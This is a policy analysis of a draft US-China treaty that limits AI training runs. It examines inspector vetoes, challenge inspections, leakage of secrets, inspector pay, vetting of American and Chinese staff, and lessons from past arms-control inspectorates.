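Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the Director-General of a technical body for four years and could dismiss them early. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of less than 10²² operations need no permission. For runs in between, the company must let the technical body examine its training code and data, then wait for on-site inspectors representing the United States and China to both approve the run in writing. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either may refuse or demand changes.

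This double veto would give the inspectors a lot of work. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would take about 17 minutes. A large company might want several approvals a day, so the inspectors would have to live nearby, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. The technical body could at least approve small changes to a run in advance.

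The arrangement resembles party-on-party inspection because the inspectors would represent their governments, but the rule covers every country that joins. A French company would need an American and a Chinese signature, but France's signature would not be required in either country. At an American company, the Chinese signature would matter much more than the American one, because Washington can already restrain the company by law.

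### When an inspector refuses in bad faith

Suppose an American company wants to train a medical model using only approved methods, and the Chinese inspector refuses to sign because Beijing wants to hold back a competitor. The article on training does not require her to give a reason or to decide by a deadline. Washington can complain to Beijing, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is poor, Washington can go to the Executive Council, but the Council can't act without China's agreement. The Director-General could exempt medical technology from the rules, but China could veto the exemption.

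Washington's best remaining option is to have its own inspectors in China refuse to sign. The threat of retaliation helped protect the resident missile inspectors from petty restrictions, and it might work here as long as both countries have similar amounts to lose. A government whose companies had few training runs waiting could keep refusing for longer. A company waiting for a signature would not have to leave its chips idle, because the draft lets companies keep running existing models.

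A bad-faith inspector might gain more by asking questions than by refusing to sign. The technical body can request any further documents about a run, and the inspectors can require changes. An inspector could therefore hint that her signature depends on seeing more of the company's work. Her superiors could defend this as diligence, because an honest inspector confused by unusual code would ask for the same documents.

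A deadlock over a training run would still do less damage than the deadlocks in Korea, which helped whoever was cheating. It would keep a model untrained, which suits a treaty intended to stop AI from advancing but would be much less suitable for an agreement meant to let most training continue. Under the second kind of agreement, an inspector's refusal could lapse after a few days unless the inspector named the forbidden method or the missing record and the technical body's staff agreed. But Washington and Beijing would then have to give up their veto over the technical body on this point.

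### The suspect has a vote

Article X of the proposal by Scher and colleagues requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, China would have to vote for the inspection and approve the members of the team, so deadlock would help a state that was cheating. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention gives the suspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

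If both governments agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let the team in. During that time, others could watch the site, and officials from a member state could search people and vehicles leaving it. That should stop anyone from moving thousands of chips, but staff could still delete records. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

A state suspected of violations would still face risks if it vetoed an inspection. Under the draft, governments would keep using their own intelligence services, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. States could impose sanctions or even launch military strikes on credible evidence of a forbidden project. Blocking an inspection that might have resolved the doubt in a day would be dangerous, because the state could not be sure how its rival would interpret the refusal.

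Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose removing the vote on whether to inspect. Their organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and any data that companies volunteered. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. However, somebody would have to define an anomaly, a suspect could withhold the voluntary data, and a host state could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

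### What leaves the building

The draft treaty bans inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site, which would make it harder to steal model weights.

But much of the information would leave the company through official channels. On request, the company must give the technical body copies of the model during and after training. Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, but Article XIII denies governments access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide which article prevails for model weights. That exception does not cover inspection results, so China would receive even a Norwegian inspector's findings about an American company.

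The treaty also bans research into better training methods, which would gradually reduce the number of secrets worth taking. Inspectors would mostly read code that used methods both governments already knew from the approved list. The worst losses would probably come at the start, when companies had to disclose their private methods to get them onto the list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

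In the follow-up paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) looks for ways to show inspectors less. He suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. Both sides would need to know that nobody had manipulated the system and that it had seen the real code. Scher also proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk companies, like the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at power plants since 1978. He deliberately leaves open who would staff the international body, which he calls mainly a political question.

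### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read code, messages, experiment logs and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. AI Frontiers claims that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors would need little new equipment. With this access, they could enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

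AI Frontiers answers the objection that this invites espionage by arguing that governments can already steal these secrets. Engineers change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) partly supports this argument, warning that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents. Harack and colleagues present an extreme version as a hypothetical, in which inspections would not weaken security because a rival's spies already knew everything they might accidentally reveal.

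In practice, a spy gets only partial information. An engineer whom Beijing has recruited can describe her own project, perhaps months late, and her handlers can't easily tell whether she has understood it or the company has misled her. She also risks prison each time she copies a file. An inspector would have legal access to current records from every project and could ask the engineers to explain anything unclear.

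A company's logs are worth more to a rival than its ideas, because they record which ideas work at large scale. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop. A competent rival could rediscover many of those methods with little computing power. But engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones still work takes far more computing power.

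AI Frontiers suggests limiting post-training, the further training that refines a finished model, by measuring how much more capable each round makes it. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the company's files for violations. To find forbidden progress, they would have to ask which methods had produced the biggest gains, so enforcement might produce a list of the methods a spy would want.

The same files would reveal how the company protects its model weights, which would help hackers steal the weights. So AI Frontiers is probably right that the main ideas will spread, but wrong to infer that full access "wouldn't represent much of a change". Its comparison with American and Russian warhead inspections is weak for the same reason, because those inspectors never saw the warheads' designs.

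### Does the leader lose more than the follower?

President Trump said in September 2026 that he did not want to share AI with China because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would take only about six months to catch up if the United States stopped. A long lead would be evidence against the claim that everything leaks, unless it came from better chips and more money, which inspectors could not take home.

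How much each side would lose depends on what its rival has already stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies have discovered 100 useful methods and Chinese companies 40. If Chinese spies already know 70 of the 100 and American spies know 10 of the 40, full inspections would reveal 30 new methods to each side. If Chinese spies know only 20, inspections would reveal 80 American methods and still only 30 Chinese ones. AI Frontiers identifies Chinese nationals at American companies as a possible source of leaks and mentions no similar group of Americans in China. If leaks do flow mainly toward China, Washington has more to learn from inspections than its lead suggests.

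China would have its own reasons to hesitate. A Chinese company that had learned to work with the weaker chips Washington lets it buy would be showing its methods to Americans, who could use them on better chips.

Neither side could lawfully use a forbidden method while the agreement lasted. The leader would be at risk mainly if the agreement collapsed, because the follower could then immediately use everything its inspectors had learned. Washington would therefore have to believe the agreement would last before accepting inspections this thorough, but Russia and the United States stopped inspecting each other after decades of practice.

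### What China's rules allow now

Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind an AI service offered to the public. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a company while it develops a model, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The American idea of placing outside evaluators in AI companies is also still only a proposal. China would need new legal powers to admit foreign inspectors, particularly to let them see models a company had built only for its own use.

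It is also unclear which Chinese agency would send inspectors abroad. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that several ministries and China's internet regulator share oversight of AI. Lee and Hedlin expect that binding agreements each side can verify will take a long time.

Some Chinese scholars are nevertheless working on the problem. Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The paper argues that being able to check each other's commitments could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. These scholars endorse verification as individuals, and their support does not commit Beijing to admitting American inspectors.

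### The pay gap

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Even the lowest of those engineering salaries is almost four times the highest inspector salary. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects, whereas chemical inspectors had fewer lucrative alternatives.

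Two governments that wanted to pay AI inspectors properly could afford to. The OPCW fields about 100 inspectors. Paying the same number $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of 100,000 H100 chips at the 2025 prices in the draft treaty. But $300 million is far more than governments now spend on such work. The Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. The whole budget would pay for thirty engineers at $500,000 each, or five at $3 million.

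Low salaries would also affect the inspectors' loyalty. A government could top up its own citizens' pay, which would give it much of the influence it has over staff it seconds, even if an international organisation had formally hired them. A company could hint at a well-paid job later. People who had made their fortunes in AI might accept a modest salary, but many would own shares in the companies they were inspecting.

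High pay would not keep an inspector's knowledge current either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so they would change at least three times while an inspector served the OPCW's usual seven years. An AI inspectorate would have to give its staff time for their own technical work.

Balancing nationalities would slow recruitment further. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites reports that the European Commission's AI Office has struggled to fill posts, including senior ones, partly because of pressure to represent different member states, even though those countries are allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that an international AI agency would consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency would be easier to staff but could not inspect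 China.

Some of the work needs fewer highly paid staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides could watch the gates of data centres together, as the missile inspectors did, and that inspectors could install their own cameras to check that nobody moved the chips. Guards and technicians could do most of this work.

### Assessors who cannot go straight home

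Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre, preferably in a neutral country, where computers would do most of the checking of code and models. A human assessor would step in when the automated tests found something odd or one side disputed the result. The assessor would see only what the inspected state had agreed to show, and would send each government a one-bit verdict, yes or no. A hundred verdicts would carry at most 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, so a dishonest assessor could leak very little through them.

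The assessor's memory is harder to control. For moderately sensitive material, Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. For the most sensitive, they consider making assessors live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, though they admit this would be unworkable in most cases. Assessors could see the most secret material early and then do less sensitive work until they were free to leave, which would make the isolation more bearable.

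These restrictions could make a rival state's citizen acceptable as an assessor. A Chinese assessor who could not return to a Chinese company or ministry for two years would bring home knowledge at least one technical cycle old, by the Uppsala estimate. But the ban on working for any state would rule out officials on secondment, so the assessors would have to be independent employees. Somebody would also have to pay them while they could not work. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year would lose at least $1 million over the two years.

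A government that receives only a yes or no also has to take it on trust. Washington would have no evidence to check a verdict that a Chinese model was legal, so it would want an American assessor to give it, and Beijing would want a Chinese assessor for American models. Using one assessor from each country would at least reveal a disagreement, but neither could explain it without disclosing the material they had both promised to protect.

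### Nobody checks the inspectors

In the draft treaty, both the accused and the accuser must approve the team for a challenge inspection. The article on training gives the host no such right over the inspectors who approve training runs, although they would be present far more often. The United States could still refuse a Chinese inspector a visa, but the article does not provide for a replacement, and the run could not start without a Chinese signature. Scher suggests research into lie detectors for questioning AI researchers and officials who might know of secret projects, but does not suggest using them on the inspectors.

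AI Frontiers warns that a foreign government could bribe or coerce employees of AI companies into spying, but it describes no way to check the inspectors, who would see more than most employees. Such checks would matter even if the secrets leaked anyway, because an American inspector with debts could also take Chinese money to overlook a forbidden training run. Washington would then be worse off than with no inspector, because it would believe the inspector's report.

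An AI inspectorate could borrow rules from auditing and banking on which jobs inspectors may take after they leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses placing outside evaluators in AI companies, notes that American law bars senior auditors from taking senior financial posts with a client for a year. Senior bank examiners may not accept pay from banks they have examined for a similar period. Such rules stop inspectors from being lenient in the hope of a job. They would do less to protect AI secrets. An American who had read a Chinese company's code would be most valuable to its American competitors, and a ban on joining the Chinese company would not stop her from working for them.

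## Vetting American and Chinese citizens for an international body

Anyone who vets inspectors for an AI agreement must first decide whose interests the inspectors should serve. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, United Nations staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar rules, and an AI inspectorate that employed international civil servants would need one too. Inspectors may still care about their own countries under such a rule. An American inspector may hope that American companies stay ahead, as long as she doesn't let Washington tell her where to look or what to report.

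The United States and China have both accepted Article 100 of the UN Charter but have strained the staff independence it requires. Washington spent three decades checking whether Americans at the UN were loyal to the United States. Beijing has treated some Chinese staff as its own officials on loan.

### Washington's loyalty checks, 1953 to 1986

In 1952 a Senate subcommittee questioned Americans on the UN's staff about communism, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who refused to answer. A commission of lawyers advised Lie not to employ any American he reasonably believed to be spying on the United States or subverting it, and said the US government should give him the information he needed to decide. President Truman ordered checks on the UN's American staff in January 1953.

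The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) sets out the procedure as later presidents amended it. The UN Secretary-General sent Washington the name of each American he employed or was considering. For minor jobs of up to six months, officials searched only the State Department's files. For other jobs, they also searched the files of the FBI, the civil service and, where appropriate, military intelligence. If they found anything "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full investigation. A Loyalty Board of at least three civil servants then decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government. The person could have a hearing, with a lawyer, before the Secretary of State sent the board's opinion to the UN.

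The UN's Administrative Tribunal ruled in 1953 that Lie had dismissed some of the Americans unlawfully. The next year, the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had to honour the tribunal's awards. These rulings helped people who already had UN jobs, but the checks on applicants continued.

The board's opinion was formally only advice, but according to congressional testimony from the early 1960s, the UN did not put Americans on its payroll until the US government had finished investigating them. The number of dismissals understated the programme's effect. By 1963 only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds, but according to the same testimony, the UN had in many instances decided not to hire someone for that reason.

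Two applicants successfully challenged the executive order that required loyalty checks on Americans seeking jobs at international organizations. One was David Ozonoff, a doctor who had gone through a full FBI investigation in 1970 for a six-month appointment at the World Health Organization. When he wanted to work there again, he sued to avoid a second investigation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, in *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak* (1984), ruled that the order violated his right to free speech because it let officials count political advocacy against an applicant. The judges also noted that the government had not identified any tangible harm that would result if it did not screen people like him.

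William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books on China, had received three US loyalty clearances to advise a UN grassland project in Inner Mongolia. The fourth clearance took about twenty months, and he did not get that year's UN job. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order that required these clearances. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) reports that the court also forbade the government to advise any international organisation on the loyalty of Hinton or any other American. The government appealed, then asked to drop the appeal. The Loyalty Board's rules were still in the federal code in May 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Operations of the International Organizations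 Employees Loyalty Board*.

One of the government's arguments in Hinton's case would come up again in any AI inspectorate that balanced its teams by nationality. Government lawyers said that an international organisation might put an American on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that the person fairly represented American interests. The court replied that this turned loyalty into a test of political orthodoxy. But the lawyers had noticed a real difficulty. If a team includes four Americans so that Washington will believe its report, Washington has to trust those four, even though under Article 100 they are not there to represent it.

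The ruling probably leaves room for narrower vetting. The judge declined to decide whether the President had any power over such hiring. He objected that the order used undefined terms, applied to every job, however harmless, and let officials pass damaging information to the employer before the applicant could answer it. A new law could cover only the inspectors who would read a rival's training code. It could list specific conduct, such as taking undisclosed money from a foreign government, and let applicants respond before officials told the inspectorate anything. Washington would also have to deal with the 1986 injunction, which is broad enough to forbid even a favourable report.

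### Chinese staff at the UN and Interpol

In 1984 the UN hired three Chinese citizens, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, to write up its meetings in Chinese. Knox writes in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* that they had just finished a UN language course in Beijing. Their five-year contracts listed them as "on secondment from the Government of China". They did well, and in 1989 their department recommended them for appointments that could become permanent.

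The UN instead asked Beijing to extend their secondment by two years. The Chinese mission agreed to about three months and said it would recommend successors. By then the three had protested against the crushing of the student demonstrations in Beijing, and they said they were afraid to go home. They offered to resign from any post they held in the Chinese government. The UN ended their employment at the end of January 1990, and they challenged the decision before the UN Administrative Tribunal.

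They also alleged that the Chinese government forced its citizens at the UN to hand over their salaries. Six Chinese reporters had joined at the same time, and by their account the government kept the three who paid and dropped the three who refused. The UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* records the claim and the UN's reply that the Secretary-General was examining such deductions in general.

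The UN's reasons for letting the three go are worrying, whatever it owed them under their contracts. UN officials said that Chinese diplomats were the main users of the Chinese-language service and had to have confidence in its staff. They also did not want to disrupt the rotation of staff from Beijing, because it sustained the training course that supplied qualified recruits. Beijing's control over the supply of Chinese-language staff therefore gave it considerable influence over who stayed, without instructing any of them. An AI inspectorate that found its Chinese experts through one ministry would be open to the same influence. Beijing could also say that it had no confidence in a report by a Chinese inspector who had fallen out with it.

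Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, ran the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. In a 2018 interview on Chinese television, he said Chinese UN officials would "undoubtedly defend our country's interests" on matters of China's sovereignty and security, according to the human-rights group ISHR (2021).

Wu may have been describing something he had done. Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017) recounts that in April 2017 UN security officers confronted Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist based in Germany, at a forum on indigenous peoples at the UN's New York headquarters, although he had full accreditation. An article in European Interest, sympathetic to the Uyghur organisation that Isa led, says Wu mentioned on television that he had ordered Isa's expulsion. Wu limited his remark to sovereignty and security, so a Chinese official might still be free to be impartial about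 most of the UN's work. A Chinese AI inspector would have little of that freedom, because Beijing regards advanced AI as a security matter.

Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation based in France, and a Chinese vice-minister of public security when he disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018. After his wife reported him missing, Beijing announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery, though his wife has called the case political. Interpol kept operating because its president is elected and does not run its daily work. No contract or immunity could protect Meng once he was in China. A Chinese inspector who visited family in China would know she faced the same risk, and so would the American company whose code she was inspecting.

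### What Chinese law asks of an inspector

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches in practice, and Chinese officials say that it does not oblige anyone to break other countries' laws. On its face, though, the law would force a Chinese inspector approached by an intelligence officer to choose between obeying it and keeping her promise to the inspectorate. American law puts no such general duty on citizens, but an intelligence service can use inspectors without one, as the United States did with UN inspectors in Iraq.

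Beijing could exempt inspectors from the duty, and an AI agreement ought to require that exemption. Washington could read the exemption but could not tell whether China's security services observed it. It would still help an honest inspector, because she could refuse a request without breaking the law.

China's Counter-Espionage Law raises problems for American inspectors working there. Since its revision in 2023, it has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. That could easily include a compute log from a large Chinese data centre. Treaty immunity might protect an American inspector who copied a figure from the log, but the Chinese engineer who explained it to her would have none. Unless the agreement also protected the host's employees, they would have good reason to say as little as possible.

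China's law on state secrets gives the government control over which experts can apply. People whose work involves secrets need permission to leave the country, and restrictions on their travel and employment continue for a period after they leave the job. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might disclose confidential information or that American officials might detain them. An inspectorate could advertise openly in China, but only applicants whom the government allowed to leave could take up a post abroad.

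### When showing code counts as an export

Even if the United States admits a Chinese inspector, its export law can keep her from seeing the technology she came to inspect. The government treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, so a San Francisco laboratory that let her read controlled code would be exporting it to China. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that some exceptions let companies share such technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

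Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that person must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. This process would be tedious for permanent staff and impossible for a challenge inspection that had to begin within a day. Under the stricter rules on military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

It can also be hard to tell in advance what an inspector will see. These controls do not cover all AI code, but a model outside them can still produce an answer that falls under them. If a Chinese inspector tested whether an American model would help someone design a chemical weapon, and it did, she would have received the design. Just Security suggests that companies record what employees ask their most powerful internal models and what the models answer, and keep some foreign employees off weapons tests altogether. An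 inspectorate could do both, but if it kept Chinese inspectors off the weapons tests at American companies, Beijing would have to take the results on trust.

Rules on foreign access can change quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. A similar order during an inspection could lock out every non-American inspector, even if no one had objected to any of them individually.

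American export rules contain an exception for goods and technology that the IAEA and the OPCW need for official inspections. An AI inspectorate would have to be added to that exception, and the wording would have to cover what inspectors read in a company's files as well as the equipment they carry. It would also have to protect employees who answer inspectors' questions. Congress could include these changes in the law that puts the agreement into effect.

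### Three possible vetters

An inspector's own government knows the most about her. In the United States, several million people hold security clearances, according to Open Casebook's *Security Clearances and Background Investigations*, so the investigators, files and questionnaires already exist. The government can check tax records, arrests, debts, foreign relatives and previous jobs, and compare them with what its intelligence agencies know. China's government can presumably check its own citizens at least as thoroughly. Asia Society identifies the Ministry of State Security as the main Chinese body handling intelligence and state-security risks.

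However, home governments vet for loyalty to themselves. Under a 2017 American executive order reproduced by JURIST, vetting should ensure that people who work for the government "are and continue to be loyal to the United States". That test is sensible for a diplomat, but it could favor the wrong people when choosing inspectors who must resist pressure from Washington. A home government also won't expose an agent it has planted itself, and in China the ministry that vetted a candidate might be the one that had recruited her as an agent.

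Politics can narrow the pool of candidates further. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. AI inspectors need experience at a leading laboratory more than anything else. An administration in a dispute with one company could exclude that company's former employees when vetting American candidates, and the inspectorate might never learn why it had so few to choose from.

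The host state has the strongest reason to look for spies among the other side's citizens, and its intelligence service can check their names, as it can with IAEA inspectors. But neither the FBI nor the Ministry of State Security could easily explain a refusal. If the FBI knew from an informer in Beijing that a candidate was an agent, saying so might get the informer killed.

According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a job candidate. A refusal based on good evidence would therefore look the same as one meant to keep out a talented inspector.

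The inspectorate would have no reason to favour either side but, like the IAEA, it would have no intelligence service. Besides checking degrees and references, it could read a candidate's published work, interview former colleagues and require a statement of finances. After hiring her, it could see things that governments cannot, such as which files she opens and whether her questions go beyond her task. It would also pay her salary, so it could ask for proof that she keeps the money. That check might have exposed the payments that Qiu and his colleagues alleged.

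The vetters would also need a standard that allows for foreign contacts. Screening under American rules on military technology covers "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there and continuing contact with their citizens. An American who inspects Chinese data centres will acquire both by doing her job. The best candidates may already have such contacts. According to figures cited by Just Security, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. An engineer who grew up in Wuhan and became an American citizen could read both sides' code and staff messages, but each government might suspect her of working for the other. A fairer test would be whether she had concealed any of her contacts.

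The depth of the check could depend on the job, as it does for American government posts. Someone who counts chips might need only an identity check and a search of sanctions lists. For someone who reads training code, all three vetters should look at finances, contacts and past employers.

### How much would screening help?

Nobody knows how many applicants would be agents or how many agents screening would catch, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose 400 qualified people apply, 20 of them secretly work for a government, and screening catches 60% of the agents but wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. Screening would then remove 12 agents and 38 honest people, leaving 350 candidates, 8 of them agents.

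If the inspectorate picks a team of eight at random from the 350, the chance that the first member is honest is 342 in 350. The chance that the second is honest too is then 341 in 349, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives an 83% chance that the whole team is honest, and so a 17% chance that it includes at least one agent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | People left | Agents left | Chance of an agent in a team of eight |
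|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 8 | 17% |
| No screening at all | 400 | 20 | 34% |
| Screening catches 30% of agents | 356 | 14 | 28% |
| Screening catches 90% of agents | 344 | 2 | 5% |
| Screening rejects 30% of honest people | 274 | 8 | 21% |
| 10 of the applicants are agents | 355 | 4 | 9% |
| 40 of the applicants are agents | 340 | 16 | 32% |

Screening is worth doing because it halves the risk in the basic case. But if officials reject three times as many honest people and catch no more agents, the risk rises, because the same eight agents remain in a smaller group. Even in the basic case, 38 of the 50 people rejected are innocent, which is a good reason to keep rejections confidential and let people answer the allegations where secrecy allows.

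The risk also adds up over repeated inspections. If the inspectorate drew a new random team for each of ten inspections, the chance that at least one team included an agent would be about 85%. Smaller teams help a little. A random pair has less than a 5% chance of including an agent on any one inspection, but a pair is also easier to bribe or deceive.

These sums assume that every agent is equally likely to be caught, but the odds would depend on who the agent worked for and who did the vetting. Suppose that ten of the twenty agents had been planted by their own governments and that the rival had recruited the other ten. A home government might catch nine of the recruited agents, but it would catch none of those it had planted. If it were the only vetter, eleven agents would remain, and the risk to a team would be 23%, assuming it still rejected 10% of honest people. The host government would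 be more likely to catch the planted agents, so checks by both governments would be more useful than two checks by the same one.

Assuming random selection is also optimistic, because an intelligence service would want its agents in the jobs with the best access. If only twenty inspectors could judge training code and one was an agent, a team of eight drawn from them would include the agent 40% of the time. An inspectorate should therefore expect to send a spy into a laboratory eventually, and limit what any one inspector can read there.

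### Re-checks, money and the next job

A check at the time of hiring cannot catch someone whom a government recruits later. Suppose 350 people joined, eight of them agents, and each year 1% of the honest ones started working for a government. After seven years, the usual limit on service at the OPCW, there would be about 23 new agents, and the chance that a team of eight included at least one agent would have risen from 17% to 53%. The 1% is a guess, but even at half that rate the new agents would outnumber the original eight.

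The American government used to rely on reinvestigating people with high clearances every few years and now also continuously monitors records such as arrests and debts. An inspectorate could not see such records without help from each inspector's government, but it could repeat its own interviews and financial checks every year. It could not dismiss everyone who failed, because if each annual check wrongly rejected 10% of honest staff, fewer than half of them would remain after seven years. It should instead move an inspector with a doubtful result to less sensitive work while someone looks into it.

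Financial disclosure is the easiest of these checks to agree on, because it does not require anyone to judge loyalty. The UN already collects confidential annual statements from senior staff and people who handle purchasing or investments. AI inspectors would need to declare shares in AI companies, loans, gifts, and any payment to or from their own government, including salary top-ups. A careful agent would omit secret payments, but if the inspectorate found them, it could dismiss her for a false statement without having to prove espionage, which would often be impossible.

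Limits on later employment would need the force of law in both countries. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements. China's restrictions on people who have handled state secrets protect Chinese secrets, not what a Chinese inspector has learned in an American laboratory. Her government would have little reason to stop her from using that knowledge at home, and might want it more than anyone else.

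The inspectorate could give an inspector a financial reason to stay away from AI companies and government AI work after she leaves. If it withheld $100,000 of her pay in each of seven years, it could pay her the $700,000 over the two years after she left, as long as she reported each new job and avoided that work. This would not require action by either country's courts. A company or a ministry could still offer her more than she would lose, but the host would at least learn from missing or altered job reports that it should change whatever she had seen.

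## What the cases share, and a worked staffing plan

Governments have tried most of the obvious ways to staff an inspectorate that at least one of them distrusts. This comparison excludes the test-ban control posts because nobody built them.

| Inspectorate | Employer | Nationalities | Who vetted | Who could refuse an inspector | How secrets were protected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
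| Korean commission, inspections 1953–56 | Four governments | Swedish, Swiss, Polish, Czechoslovak | Their own governments, if anyone | Nobody | Secret designs off limits; the North also withheld documents | Tied votes, then closure after three years |
| IAEA, since 1957 | The agency | Many | The agency checks qualifications; hosts can investigate names | Each inspected state | Escorts and managed access | Lasted, but lost key experts in Iran |
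| American and Soviet or Russian missile inspections, 1988–2020 | The inspecting government, plus contractors | Only the rival's citizens | The inspecting government | The host, mostly on narrow grounds | Escorts, covers over warheads | Stopped by the pandemic, ended by the war in Ukraine |
| ABACC, since 1992 | Home industry pays; the agency directs | Argentine and Brazilian | The government that proposes them | Both countries' commissioners, before listing | Hidden centrifuges | Still running |
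| UNSCOM, 1991–98 | Mostly governments | 35, with many Americans and Britons | The governments that lent them | Nobody, though Iraq expelled Americans | Few legal limits on access | Spying scandal, then replacement |
| UNMOVIC, inspections 2002–03 | The UN | 60 among its staff in Iraq | The UN, without security checks | Nobody | No intelligence passed back to governments | Sixteen weeks, ended by invasion |
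| OPCW, since 1997 | The organisation | Many | The organisation; hosts can investigate names | Each member state | Escorts, secrecy agreements | Lasted, but Syria kept one team out for over two years |

Vetting was weak almost everywhere. Governments checked the people they sent mainly for loyalty to the government, and the international organisations had no security service to check anyone's debts or contacts.

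### Hosts hid things

Most hosts assumed that inspectors would report to their own governments, so they hid their most sensitive equipment. The Americans and Russians covered their warheads, and Brazil kept its centrifuges out of sight even though relations with Argentina were good by then. Hosts also screened inspectors when they could, but they still hid this equipment from the inspectors they accepted.

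ABACC is a partial exception, because Argentina and Brazil each let the other's inspectors return to jobs in their home nuclear industry and trust them to keep quiet about what they saw. UNSCOM is another, because a defeated Iraq had to open everything. But the Security Council also told inspectors to respect Iraqi sovereignty, and Iraq disputed visits to presidential palaces and security offices. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective on both inspectorates in Iraq, concludes that a mandate should be as specific as possible, because both sides will exploit loose wording.

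Hiding secrets from inspectors works only when they can check compliance with the agreement without seeing those secrets. This is possible for warheads but not yet for training code.

### Bans on a nationality usually followed a political breakdown

Iran barred 38 inspectors a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, and Iraq expelled American inspectors when it expected a US attack. The United States barred Russian inspectors even later in its dispute with Russia, ten months after Russia had refused an American inspection. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) records that Moscow had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020. The ban therefore did not stop any inspectors who were about to travel. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy's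 view that "whatever insulation there was between arms control and U.S.-Russian relations is gone".

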